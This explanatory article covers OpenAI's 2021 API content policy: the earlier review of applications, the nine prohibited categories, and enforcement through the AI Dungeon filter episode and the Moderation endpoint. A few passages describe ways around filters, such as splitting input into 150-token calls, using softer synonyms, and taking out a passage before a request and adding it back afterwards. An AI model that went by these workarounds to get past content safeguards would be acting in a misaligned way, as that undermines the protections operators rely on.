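# OpenAI's 2021 API content policy and its prohibited categories

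## How OpenAI reviewed applications before it had a content policy

In November 2021 OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, published a list of nine kinds of content that nobody could knowingly use its API to generate, including hate, harassment, spam and malware. The API (application programming interface) is a paid online service that lets developers' programs send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. The list was OpenAI's first content policy, although the company initially called it "content guidelines". That same week, OpenAI opened the API to all developers in the countries it supported.

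For the API's first seventeen months, OpenAI had relied mainly on reviewing applications. Its staff looked at each application that a developer wanted to launch on the API and decided whether to allow that kind of product. Here, the developer is whoever builds the application, and the end user is whoever types into it.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI launched the API on 11 June 2020 to give access to GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. Given the first lines of a recipe, it writes the rest, and given a few worked examples of a task, it often completes the next one correctly. In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) described a "text in, text out" interface that people could try on virtually any task in English.

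The API began as a private beta, which was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early customers included Reddit and the study-tool maker Quizlet. Other developers joined a waiting list while OpenAI vetted them by hand, ITPro later reported in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*. By late March 2021, the API had more than 300 live applications and tens of thousands of developers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

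OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model through an API instead of publishing it for anyone to download. Selling access would pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used a downloaded copy. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could cut off a customer or narrow the rules later, but could not recall a model that people had already copied. This is a good argument for keeping control of the model, though it leaves the company to decide who gets access and why. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 raised that question.

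### Judging a use and judging content

A company in OpenAI's position can judge an application's use, meaning what it is for, who its end users are and how much freedom it gives them, or it can judge content, meaning what a given piece of text says. The two judgments can differ. A tool that writes tweets in bulk is a worrying use even if every tweet so far has been harmless, because the next customer may want ten thousand tweets about an election. A grammar corrector is an innocuous use, but someone can still run a hateful pamphlet through it.

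Before November 2021, OpenAI's published rules dealt mostly with uses rather than content. Some content was already prohibited. When OpenAI (2021) announced the nine categories, it said that hate speech "remains prohibited" and that its policies had always ruled out uses contrary to its charter. But developers had no list of prohibited content, only use-case guidelines that described which kinds of application OpenAI would approve. At launch, OpenAI also described misuses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support) as "use-cases" for which it would end a customer's access.

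Starting with uses was practical. GPT-3 accepts any input, so nobody could list in advance everything it might write, as one participant in the workshop on GPT-3 pointed out. An application is much easier to describe. In *Structured Access*, a study of how developers can offer AI systems at arm's length, Shevlane (2022) gives the example of a company that does not want its model to diagnose patients. The company could try to remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want to build a diagnosis tool. Shevlane calls the second approach a "procedural" control, and OpenAI's review amounted to a control of this kind.

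### What the reviewers asked

By September 2020 the review was mandatory, and OpenAI had published its review questions. OpenAI asked whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. None of these questions was about the wording of any particular output.

OpenAI considered open-endedness a key factor in its reviews. An application was open-ended if people could generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts with nothing to slow them down. A developer could make a product less open-ended by capping the length of inputs and outputs, limiting its topics, filtering the results, restricting who could log in, or having a person check the text before it was used.

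Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. OpenAI's documentation suggested that this would probably be acceptable, though the company was keen to keep developers from building a chatbot that would talk about anything. The developer can build the mathematics chatbot without altering GPT-3. The application keeps a hidden template containing two mathematics questions with correct answers and a question about an American presidential election with a polite refusal. It adds the end user's question at the bottom and sends the full text to the API. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it should answer a question about triangles and decline one about politics, but this depends on the model generalising from three examples.

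### The grades of approval

The use-case guidelines sorted applications into those OpenAI would almost always approve, those it would consider case by case, and those it disallowed. Shevlane's examples are extracting keywords from a passage (generally safe), writing social media posts (evaluated individually), and spam (disallowed). In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) builds a small application that answers questions only from a file supplied by the developer, and concludes that it falls under "Almost-always approvable". Even in this category, every application had to pass review before going live, and Tingiris warns that submitting it was the only way to be sure of the outcome.

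OpenAI's grading of use cases was sometimes unclear, as it was for chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked about an open-ended chatbot called Raven, and an OpenAI representative answered that such chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The developer responded by quoting the guidelines, which prohibited flirtatious, romantic and sexual chatbots but set a very high bar for general friendship bots instead of banning them. Under the same guidelines, OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that kept reliably to a few fixed topics. A later reply in the thread said the bar would be high, which made little practical difference to a developer deciding whether to spend months on a product.

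Some developers thought the approach was too blunt. One complained, in the thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, that the rules had changed halfway through development and ruled out their product. A reply quoted risks from OpenAI's documentation, such as a bot giving false information in a medical emergency or encouraging self-harm. The developer objected that a game character would not mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and that the ban on romance looked like a way to avoid bad publicity. The objection about games has some force, since the bans applied whatever the setting. But another poster in the thread had asked a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter whether certain racist words were racist, and it repeatedly said they were not, which may be harmful even in a fictional setting.

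OpenAI also disallowed applications that misled end users into thinking a human had written the model's responses. The rule came up when a developer, Harish, asked in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?* whether an application could just say "AI" without naming the supplier. It could, as long as end users knew that no person was writing the answers. Here too, the violation was in how the developer presented the product, even if the text itself was true.

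The guidelines kept moving during 2021. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has these entries for the months before the content policy:

- On 26 February OpenAI clarified that it did not permit Tweet and Instagram generators.
- On 12 March it added detailed requirements for case-by-case uses.
- On 4 August it added information on code generation. Codex, a model that turns plain-language instructions into code, joined the API that year.

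The February entry is hard to reconcile with Shevlane's account, in which OpenAI evaluated social media posts individually. The rule may have changed between versions, or OpenAI may have treated tools that generate posts differently from tools that help someone write them. Developers tried to draw this distinction. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?* one asked about a writing assistant that would suggest changes as the end user typed. The reply was that this probably respected the intent of the rules, because the end user had to supply the raw material.

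### The form and the two-minute video

When an application was ready, the developer filled in a request for pre-launch review. On the form, OpenAI asked the developer to confirm that they had read the use-case guidelines, describe the product in no more than five lines, and provide a video of the application running, with at most two minutes for each feature. The video had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, so that reviewers could see what happened when an end user misbehaved.

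The developer then stated how much text an end user could enter and how much the model could return, and had to justify anything above the default limits. OpenAI also asked who the end users would be, what the terms of any free trial were, and what safeguards the application would have. It suggested that the answer on safeguards might cover rate limits (caps on how many requests a person can make in a given time), content filtering, human oversight, monitoring, the handling of personal data, and a notice that an AI had produced the text. The developer could typically expect an approval, a request for more information or a refusal within two business days.

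Part of the review was ordinary business planning. *Exploring GPT-3* notes that the approval process helped OpenAI and its customers prepare for the computing load of a launch. OpenAI also explained on the form what a given budget would buy. A million tokens from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost roughly $60. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of an English word.

Under the guidelines that a developer quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*, for example, OpenAI would "sometimes" approve summarisers on two conditions. The input could be no longer than a paragraph, which OpenAI put at 150 tokens, or around 110 words. The application also had to run OpenAI's content filter, a free classifier that rated text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and keep unsafe output from appearing. A tool that condensed whole articles in one go therefore fell outside the stated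 terms, even if the articles were harmless.

The developer wanted to know whether the 150-token limit applied to everything an end user pasted in or only to each API call. After the exchange, the developer thought an application might be approved if it split 600 tokens into four calls of 150. At davinci prices, 600 tokens of input cost less than four cents. If the developer was right, the cap did little to restrict the total amount of text, which is the purpose of a rate limit. It was more likely meant to keep each summary close to a short source and make the model less likely to stray from it.

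### Project December

The best-known application to break OpenAI's rules on design launched without review. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, opened a chat service called Project December in the summer of 2020. According to *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), a long story in the San Francisco Chronicle, he used a borrowed login for the GPT-3 beta, which he was not supposed to have. An account cost $5. Users could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion named Samantha, or create their own from a descriptive paragraph and a sample line of speech. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used old messages to simulate his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier.

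The design was far from what the guidelines encouraged, since the conversations had no fixed topic, the end users wrote the characters, and nobody monitored the conversations. On the podcast CodeNewbie, Rohrer said that OpenAI had told him to record and flag conversations or stop using its API. He considered that a gross violation of his users' privacy. He also said the company worried that people would act on a chatbot's advice about how to vote or, in the worst case, about suicide. Gadgets 360 (2021) reported that OpenAI had offered him a choice between diluting the project and closing it, and that he refused to install the monitoring tool. On 1 September 2021 he posted the email that ended his access.

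As Rohrer described it, the dispute was over what the service let people do, not over anything Samantha or the simulated fiancée had written. This is largely Rohrer's account, since OpenAI made nobody available to the Chronicle, and the borrowed login might have been reason enough to act. Still, the outcome fits a rule OpenAI had published a year earlier, under which it would cut off applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users".

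### After approval

A reviewer approved a product once, based on a form and a short video, but end users kept writing new prompts for as long as the product existed. In March 2021 the API was generating 4.5 billion words a day, by OpenAI's count. Spread evenly over 300 applications, that is 15 million words per application per day. The true average was lower, because the total presumably included developers' own experiments, but a reviewer watching a demonstration could still have anticipated only a small fraction of the output.

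OpenAI said that after launch it monitored for misuse and probed applications for weaknesses. Shevlane notes that a company able to see the prompts could in principle catch a mathematics chatbot drifting into other subjects. Such monitoring can show whether a product is still what the developer promised, but it doesn't help when the product is as promised and an end user types something vile into it. That problem became public in 2021 with the text adventure game AI Dungeon. About two years after launching the API, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

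OpenAI continued to review applications before launch for about another year, until it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval in October 2022. For the eleven months before that, it had also prohibited developers from generating certain kinds of text, whatever the application was for.

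## The nine prohibited categories and what each one covered

According to its changelog, OpenAI introduced the content policy on 15 November 2021 as a new section of its use-case guidelines, titled "Content guidelines". It also revised its lists of approvable and disallowed uses and renamed the document "Usage guidelines". Three days later, it repeated the nine categories in the post that ended the waitlist. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) listed the same nine that day. OpenAI continued to review use cases, so developers now had to get a product approved and keep prohibited content out of it.

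Much of the list was not new. OpenAI already prohibited hate speech, harassment, spam and uses that went against its charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Adult content was the only category the post named as newly prohibited, and it appeared only as an example of the "certain types of content" OpenAI was prohibiting. OpenAI's reason was that its system could not yet reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses. It said it intended to allow acceptable uses within some categories as its filters improved.

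### The "knowingly" rule

OpenAI prohibited users from "knowingly generating—or allowing others to knowingly generate" content in the nine categories. The word "knowingly" mattered because GPT-3 could produce offensive text that nobody had asked for. A user who requested a bedtime story and got a description of a massacre would not have knowingly generated that content, but would have if they read it and asked for more.

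OpenAI did not explain what a person had to know to break the rule "knowingly." A novelist who requests a murder scene knows the result will be violent, but may not think it glorifies violence. If "knowingly" means only knowing what the text will contain, the novelist breaks the rule whenever OpenAI thinks the scene glorifies violence. If it also means knowing that the policy prohibits the text, people who never read the policy can't break the rule, which OpenAI probably did not want.

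Users could see warnings about content in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. They could turn the warnings off, but OpenAI reminded them in *How can I deactivate the content filter in the Playground?* that the content policy still applied.

For developers, the important words were "allowing others". End users typed most of the prompts in a finished application, and they usually had no account with OpenAI. As the rule is worded, a developer breaches it by allowing an end user to knowingly generate prohibited content, even if the developer doesn't know about it. But "allowing" must mean more than failing to prevent, or every developer would have been in breach as soon as one end user got around a filter. The rule can reasonably be read as requiring developers to forbid the content, take sensible precautions, and act when they found a violation. OpenAI offered a free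 content filter to help with this but didn't say how much precaution was enough.

Some developers passed the list on to their customers. Persana AI's *AI Content Policy* repeats OpenAI's opening rule and all nine definitions, and warns that users may be blocked for misuse. Subtxt's *Content Generation Policy*, for users of its story-planning application, presents the list as its supplier's rules. Subtxt says its application errs on the side of caution and invites writers to contact it if they find the warnings too conservative.

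### Researchers

After the nine definitions, OpenAI said it also worked with researchers who wanted to use the API for research or to build tools that address "related harms". This was more an invitation to get in touch than an exemption, since OpenAI did not say when a researcher could generate prohibited content.

Some research requires generating text about self-harm. When OpenAI staff were training a classifier to detect harmful text, they had too few examples of self-harm, so they used GPT-3 to write some. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes one of the prompts, which requests an online forum post about cutting. Details such as the narrator's age and the quality of the writing are filled in at random to make the examples more varied. An outside developer who did this without OpenAI's agreement would have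 broken the self-harm rule, at least as written.

Researchers who needed financial support to study topics such as bias and misuse could also apply for API credits, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

### The nine definitions

OpenAI defined each category in a single sentence or phrase. The right-hand column of this table gives the main thing someone would need to establish to apply the definition.

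| Category | What OpenAI prohibited | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on identity" | Stance or effect |
| Harassment | Content that "intends to harass, threaten, or bully an individual" | Intent towards a person |
| Violence | Content that promotes or glorifies violence, or "celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others" | Stance or effect |
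| Self-harm | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders | Depiction is enough |
| Adult | Content meant to arouse sexual excitement, such as descriptions of sexual activity, or content promoting sexual services, except for sex education and wellness | Depiction, where the aim is to arouse |
| Political | Content "attempting to influence the political process", or for use in campaigning | Purpose |
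| Spam | "Unsolicited bulk content" | Manner of distribution |
| Deception | Content that is "false or misleading", such as attempts at fraud or spreading disinformation | Truth |
| Malware | Attempts to produce harmful software, with viruses, ransomware and keyloggers as examples | Intent behind the software |

Although this was a content policy, the text alone was often not enough to apply it. A reader can usually recognise a hateful passage, but a paragraph about a shoe sale is spam only if the recipients didn't sign up for it. Harassment, political content and malware depend on what someone means to do with the text, and deception depends on facts outside it. In these categories OpenAI was still judging uses, as it did in its reviews, but the rule now applied to each piece of text.

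OpenAI's classifiers covered the categories that are easier to judge from the text alone. In August 2022, OpenAI introduced the Moderation endpoint, a free tool that scores text by category of harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that it would detect sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, but they did not mention political content, spam, deception or malware.

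The announcement also called the adult category "sexual". OpenAI seems to have renamed it, since Subtxt's copy of the list has "Sexual" where Persana AI's has "Adult", with the same definition. OpenAI's changelog does not record the change. The August 2022 post suggests the category had been renamed by then, but OpenAI may just have been using the classifier's own label.

### Fiction

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-3: Content policy on fantasy violence*, a writer who had run into a couple of content warnings asked whether the violence rule applied to a knight slaying a dragon or an anti-hero blowing up an evil robot. Someone replied that the policy "applies to all types of violence", advised against phrases like "blowing up", and suggested that the anti-hero triumph over the robot instead. Nothing in the thread shows that this answer came from OpenAI, so it should not be taken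 as an official ruling.

The answer is right that OpenAI made no exception for fantasy. But the definition covers only content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates suffering, which leaves out a lot of violent fiction. Taken literally, it would prohibit a ballad in which villagers cheer as the dragon bleeds to death, but permit a flat account of the same fight. The suggested synonym doesn't help, since a triumph is more of a celebration than an explosion is. It might get past a filter that detects violent words, but that wouldn't make the text comply with the policy.

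OpenAI's staff defined undesired violent content more narrowly when they designed their classifier. Markov and colleagues included threats, support for violence and extremely graphic violence, but not neutral depictions in context. They would label "I will kill you" as violence, but accepted that it might be unobjectionable in fiction. Their paper appeared nine months after the policy and did not interpret it, but it shows how people at OpenAI were thinking about the same problem.

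OpenAI's rules for images support the same reading, because they banned depictions of violence outright and its rule for text did not. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces the content policy for DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which listed "violent acts" among the things users could not create. Even a sombre picture of the knight killing the dragon would have broken that rule.

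There is still a case for giving fiction no special treatment, because anyone can add "in a story" to a request. By March 2022, the misuse OpenAI had found included people roleplaying racist fantasies, and a blanket exemption for fiction would have protected them as well.

The self-harm category covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with suicide, cutting and eating disorders as examples. As written, it prohibited a plot summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, which depicts two suicides, even if the summary treated them as a catastrophe. It arguably also prohibited a leaflet describing the signs of an eating disorder to worried parents, because OpenAI exempted sex education from the adult category but made no similar exception here. However, "promotes" and "encourages" suggest that OpenAI was mainly worried about text that makes self-harm attractive, and Markov and colleagues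 limited their category to graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it. On that reading, a novel could include a suicide as long as it did not dwell on the method.

The broad rule is easier to defend for self-harm than it would be for violence. A detailed description of a method in a novel may harm a vulnerable reader whatever the novelist thinks of suicide, and the person typing the prompt may be that reader. Such prompts were also rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, but the rule still affects novelists and counsellors whose work is about the subject.

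OpenAI cannot have meant its ban on "false" content to cover fiction, as a literal reading would, because its *Sharing & Publication Policy* expressly allowed people to publish short stories written partly with the API. The definition's two examples, fraud and disinformation, both involve getting someone to believe something untrue, which a novel sold as a novel does not do. OpenAI's documentation on risks, quoted in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, likewise prohibited intentionally "producing and disseminating misleading information".

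However, OpenAI had some reason to leave intent out of the definition. A made-up news report is harmless in a writer's account but becomes disinformation when somebody posts it as news. A rule based on falsehood can also cover a developer who keeps a medical chatbot running after learning that it gives wrong answers, even if the developer doesn't want to deceive anyone.

Subtxt told its users that, for the most part, the policy should not stop them from telling a complete story. If the AI refused a request, they could take out the offending passage, run the request, and put the passage back. This works for planning a plot, which is what Subtxt is for, but not for having the model write the scene. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* later reported this problem with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. When researchers gave it a prompt based on a summary of a *Game of Thrones* episode, it declined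 to write the script and warned that the content might violate OpenAI's usage policies.

### A letter to a legislator

Read literally, the rule prohibits using GPT-3 to write to a representative about a dangerous road junction, because even a truthful letter is an attempt to influence the political process. The reference to campaigning suggests that OpenAI was thinking of something more organised. In *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a forum poster recalled that earlier versions of the rules had given fundraising emails as an example. The poster also quoted Kim Malfacini, who helped create OpenAI's rules, telling the New York Times that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here".

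The 2021 definition does not mention scale, so a cautious developer that year would have had little reason to assume that single letters were fine. One letter about a junction is hardly scaled use, but Malfacini was speaking about scale in 2023, when OpenAI was revising its rules.

The best argument for the broad rule is that a letter from a worried resident can look exactly like one of ten thousand that a lobbying firm has ordered in residents' names. OpenAI had expected misleading political content to be a major misuse of GPT-3 and designed its early guidelines partly around that risk. At first it worried about long articles and capped the length of outputs. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. It is hard to tell an individual from a campaign from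 a few sentences, so a company that wants to stop the campaign may refuse both. Individuals then lose help with ordinary civic tasks such as writing a political letter.

### A security researcher's test program

The malware definition names keyloggers, which are programs that record what someone types. A security researcher might want to generate one to check whether antivirus software detects it, and the definition, read literally, prohibits this. However, it also lists "other software intended to impose some level of harm", and the word "other" implies that OpenAI meant keyloggers intended to cause harm. A keylogger that runs only on the researcher's own test machine has no harmful purpose.

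But the same code would also work on somebody else's machine, and OpenAI had no easy way to check who was asking or where the file would end up. It had already identified malware written with Codex as a risk. The researcher could have approached OpenAI under its offer to work with researchers, which is sensible for a planned study but awkward for someone who needs a test file that afternoon.

The definition covers content that "attempts to generate" malware, a phrase that describes a prompt better than an output. Under that wording, someone who requested ransomware would have broken the policy even if the resulting code did not run.

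### Books, posts and livestreams

The list applied to people sharing GPT-3's output as well as to those building applications. Under the sharing policy, people could post output on social media or livestream themselves using GPT-3, provided that nothing they shared violated the content policy. They had to check each generation by hand before showing it, put their own name or their company's name to it, and make clear that an AI had produced it. If they took requests from an audience, they were not to enter prompts that might lead to violations.

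OpenAI also let authors publish books written partly with the API. They had to explain the AI's role clearly, for instance in a foreword, take ultimate responsibility for the content, and avoid topics that violated the content policy. A 2022 version of the sharing policy gave examples of topics to avoid, including anything "related to" political campaigns, adult content, spam or hateful content.

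The sharing policy was stricter than the nine definitions. The political category covered text meant to influence politics or for use in a campaign, whereas the sharing policy seemed to rule out a comic novel set in a campaign office. It might also have ruled out a history of hate speech. The version now on OpenAI's website, *Sharing & publication policy*, no longer lists political campaigns among its examples. In both versions, OpenAI also instructs people not to post content that "may offend others", a much lower threshold than any of the nine categories set.

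### What the list left out

The nine categories did not include illegal activity in general, privacy, weapons or professional advice. Instructions for shoplifting, for example, need not contain hateful, violent, sexual or false content. A profile giving a private person's address and daily movements could also fall outside the categories if it was accurate and not intended to harass them. Sexual content involving children had no separate rule and came under the general ban on adult content.

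The use-case guidelines also covered some of this content, most clearly professional advice. In *Safety guidance*, the developer of the Raven chatbot understood them to rule out legal, medical and financial advice, as well as conversations about loneliness, depression and anxiety. Another poster understood from the documentation that OpenAI was interested in exploring such uses if experts in the field took part. Someone answering in a different forum thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, rejected open-ended conversational AI partly because it might stray into medical or legal advice. Handling such advice through reviews made sense because a paragraph about chest pain can be fine in a textbook but dangerous in an application that people consult instead of a doctor.

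OpenAI also raised privacy in its reviews, suggesting on its form that developers describe how they would handle personal data. This covered an application's treatment of its users' information, and would not necessarily have stopped an end user from compiling a profile of a neighbour. Developers who quoted the use-case guidelines on the forum did not mention a rule on weapons or on illegal activity in general. OpenAI may have had one, as it also changed its list of disallowed uses on 15 November 2021.

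Other OpenAI rules addressed some of these subjects. The DALL·E policy prohibited images of illegal activity, with drug use, theft and vandalism as examples, and images about the diagnosis or treatment of disease. The usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 cover all four missing subjects in some form. Weapons were not on the 2021 list of prohibited content, but OpenAI could still have acted against a developer whose product helped people build them, because it prohibited any use that went against the principles in its charter.

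## How the categories were enforced, and the case of AI Dungeon

OpenAI tried to control what people wrote with GPT-3 several months before it published the nine categories. In spring 2021 it intervened over AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, a startup with about 20 employees. A player types an action, and the model writes what happens next. The game launched in late 2019 and had over a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. It ran on an older OpenAI model before moving to GPT-3.

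In February 2021 Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told the magazine that the company wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and did not intend to police their stories. A "safe mode" kept the AI's writing mild, but players could turn it off.

### What OpenAI found

WIRED and Latitude give different accounts of how the trouble started. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* relays WIRED's report that OpenAI's monitoring had detected players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

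Latitude says in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it was the one who started the conversation with OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see what players published and OpenAI could see what passed through its API.

Latitude also says that OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit content depicting the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI's changelog has no such entry. Its entries from early 2021 are about kinds of application, and it has no section on content before 15 November. Even the November list had no separate rule about children. OpenAI may have given Latitude the rule privately, or Latitude may have used "content policy" loosely in retrospect. Utah Business reported in 2021 that the stories had violated OpenAI's terms of service, which fits either explanation.

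### The April filter

According to Latitude, OpenAI let it either build its own filters very quickly or use OpenAI's. Latitude thought OpenAI's filters were too restrictive for an adventure game because they did not allow sex or fantasy violence. It built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players, some of whom found that the AI suddenly "doesn't know what to say". The next day, Latitude explained that the test was meant to stop sexual content involving minors. By then players had found that mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger the filter. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player described a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle that the filter flagged after a swear word. In another of the player's stories, the filter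 stopped a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of content that the filter should have caught but missed.

Latitude has not explained how the filter worked, but the laptop example suggests that it reacted to an age without checking what the age described. The task was hard even for a better filter, because it would have to establish both that a scene was sexual and that someone in it was a child, and those facts can be many paragraphs apart in a long story.

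### The 188,000 adventures

Two days after the test began, a player published an analysis of stories collected through a security flaw they had found in the game. The *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) covers adventures that players created over four days in mid-April. The author left out multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening scenarios and everything the AI had written, and kept no more than five adventures per player. That left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million player inputs.

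The author then searched the inputs for two sets of words. About 31% of the adventures contained a word that the author considered exclusively sexual. Adding words that are unsuitable for work but have other uses raised the share to 46%. The author called both figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. The 31% figure is the better guide to sexual content, since the larger one may include a lot of ordinary swearing.

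The author also wrote that almost half of the game's users were involved. That does not follow, because the analysis counted adventures, and one player could account for five of them. The analysis also did not measure how many of the adventures involved children, the only ones Latitude's filter was supposed to stop. Latitude still allowed sexual stories about adults, so its filter had to find the prohibited stories among tens of thousands of permitted ones that used much of the same vocabulary.

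### Bans, human readers and a leak

The first version of the filter could also ban players automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some by mistake. Others lost their accounts over text the AI had written. Latitude had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a collection of stories, and players found unsafe material in them. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but says it then found unsafe data in OpenAI's underlying model too. A player could therefore get a prohibited scene without asking for one. Under the "knowingly" rule OpenAI published in November, that player would not have broken the policy.

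Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. The company told players that a moderator would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but might look through the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases". One player, who had used the game to work through their own experience of child sexual assault, compared the discovery to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom. Latitude says it had to moderate by hand to comply with OpenAI's rules, and that it stopped in August 2021 after players objected.

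People outside Latitude also read players' stories. In late May, someone posted about 100 excerpts from them on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a contractor who was labelling text through an outside vendor to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. It also says that it was late to tell players, partly because of bad legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

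In mid-August Latitude announced an agreement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, so the player could carry on, though with slower replies. This let OpenAI control what its own model wrote without deciding what the game allowed. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, Latitude now never moderates unpublished single-player stories, but it does limit what the AI writes.

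### Why OpenAI banned adult content

When OpenAI banned adult content that November, it said its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use. The announcement did not mention AI Dungeon, but the game fits that explanation. In a March 2022 footnote, OpenAI added that it had found erotic content to be correlated with misuse, which is a reason to watch such content closely even when a particular passage is harmless.

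GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports that Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, told WIRED about the 2021 discovery that "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic" was turning into sexual fantasies. In 2025, when OpenAI was planning to allow erotica for verified adults, Adler wrote an essay for the New York Times that attributed the ban partly to users' emotional attachment to chatbots and to OpenAI's lack of tools to manage erotic use.

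Both explanations involve a lack of tools, but they imply different conditions for lifting the ban. A sufficiently accurate filter would resolve OpenAI's 2021 concern but not the concern about attachment, because someone can become dependent on a chatbot through conversations that contain nothing prohibited. Adler's explanation came four years later, when emotional dependence on chatbots was a much more prominent worry, so hindsight may have affected its emphasis. Still, Adler was closely involved and co-wrote both OpenAI's March 2022 post and the technical paper on its later classifier.

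### One safety rating for nine categories

OpenAI's 2021 content filter rated content as safe, sensitive or unsafe. In *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, Giada asked whether the filter used a blacklist or sentiment analysis. The reply gave only the three ratings and said that the filter erred "on the side of caution".

That caution could lead the filter to flag harmless text. Osho, in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, described a harmless passage about animal names in English and Japanese that the filter labelled 2, the code for unsafe. The label's log probability, a measure of the filter's confidence, was −0.3544, and the threshold was −0.355. Both equal a probability of about 70%. Another poster replied that the text was fine because only values below the threshold counted as unsafe. Osho's reading, that the filter had judged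 the text unsafe, makes more sense because a log probability closer to zero means greater confidence, but the exchange shows how easily developers could misread the result.

A more accurate filter of this kind would still have been a poor way to enforce the content policy. A developer can't tell from the label "unsafe" whether the problem is a racial slur, a sex scene or a suicide note. A company making a war game might want to allow battles and block hate speech, but with a single rating it can only be stricter or looser about everything at once. The company also can't tell a suspended user which rule they broke. OpenAI was already testing filters for specific kinds of content with some customers when it published the nine categories.

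### The Moderation endpoint

In August 2022, OpenAI replaced this filter with the Moderation endpoint, which gave each category of harm its own score. The endpoint was free for checking text generated through OpenAI's API, but at launch OpenAI did not support using it on text from other companies' models.

The accompanying paper by Markov and colleagues divides undesired content into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It adds three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. The classifier is a small GPT model with its final layer replaced by eight outputs, one for each category and subcategory, so sexual content involving minors has its own score.

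Most of the work went into finding training examples, because prohibited text was rare. People have to label thousands of harmless texts to find a few useful ones, which makes training expensive. Rarity also means that even an accurate filter can produce mostly false flags. Suppose 0.04% of prompts are about self-harm, the rate Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. In 100,000 prompts, a filter that caught every one of these and wrongly flagged just 1% of the others would produce 40 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones.

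The researchers used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose the texts that people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of real traffic, with personal information masked. The researchers then selected some texts at random, some that scored highly, and some that the classifier was least sure about. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, about 40% of the texts selected this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random. The share containing hateful threats rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from less than one example to about thirteen in a batch of 2,000.

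Public datasets were a poor substitute for real traffic. The researchers scored classifiers from 0 to 1 on how well they found prohibited text without flagging harmless text. On OpenAI's own traffic, a classifier trained only on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised this to 0.62.

Better filters therefore depended on people reading what users had written, which had already upset AI Dungeon's players. Markov and colleagues say that OpenAI obtained consent from all customers whose data it used to train its moderation models. That is hard to reconcile with Latitude's complaint about the leaked stories, unless OpenAI used those stories for something else or treated its terms of service as consent.

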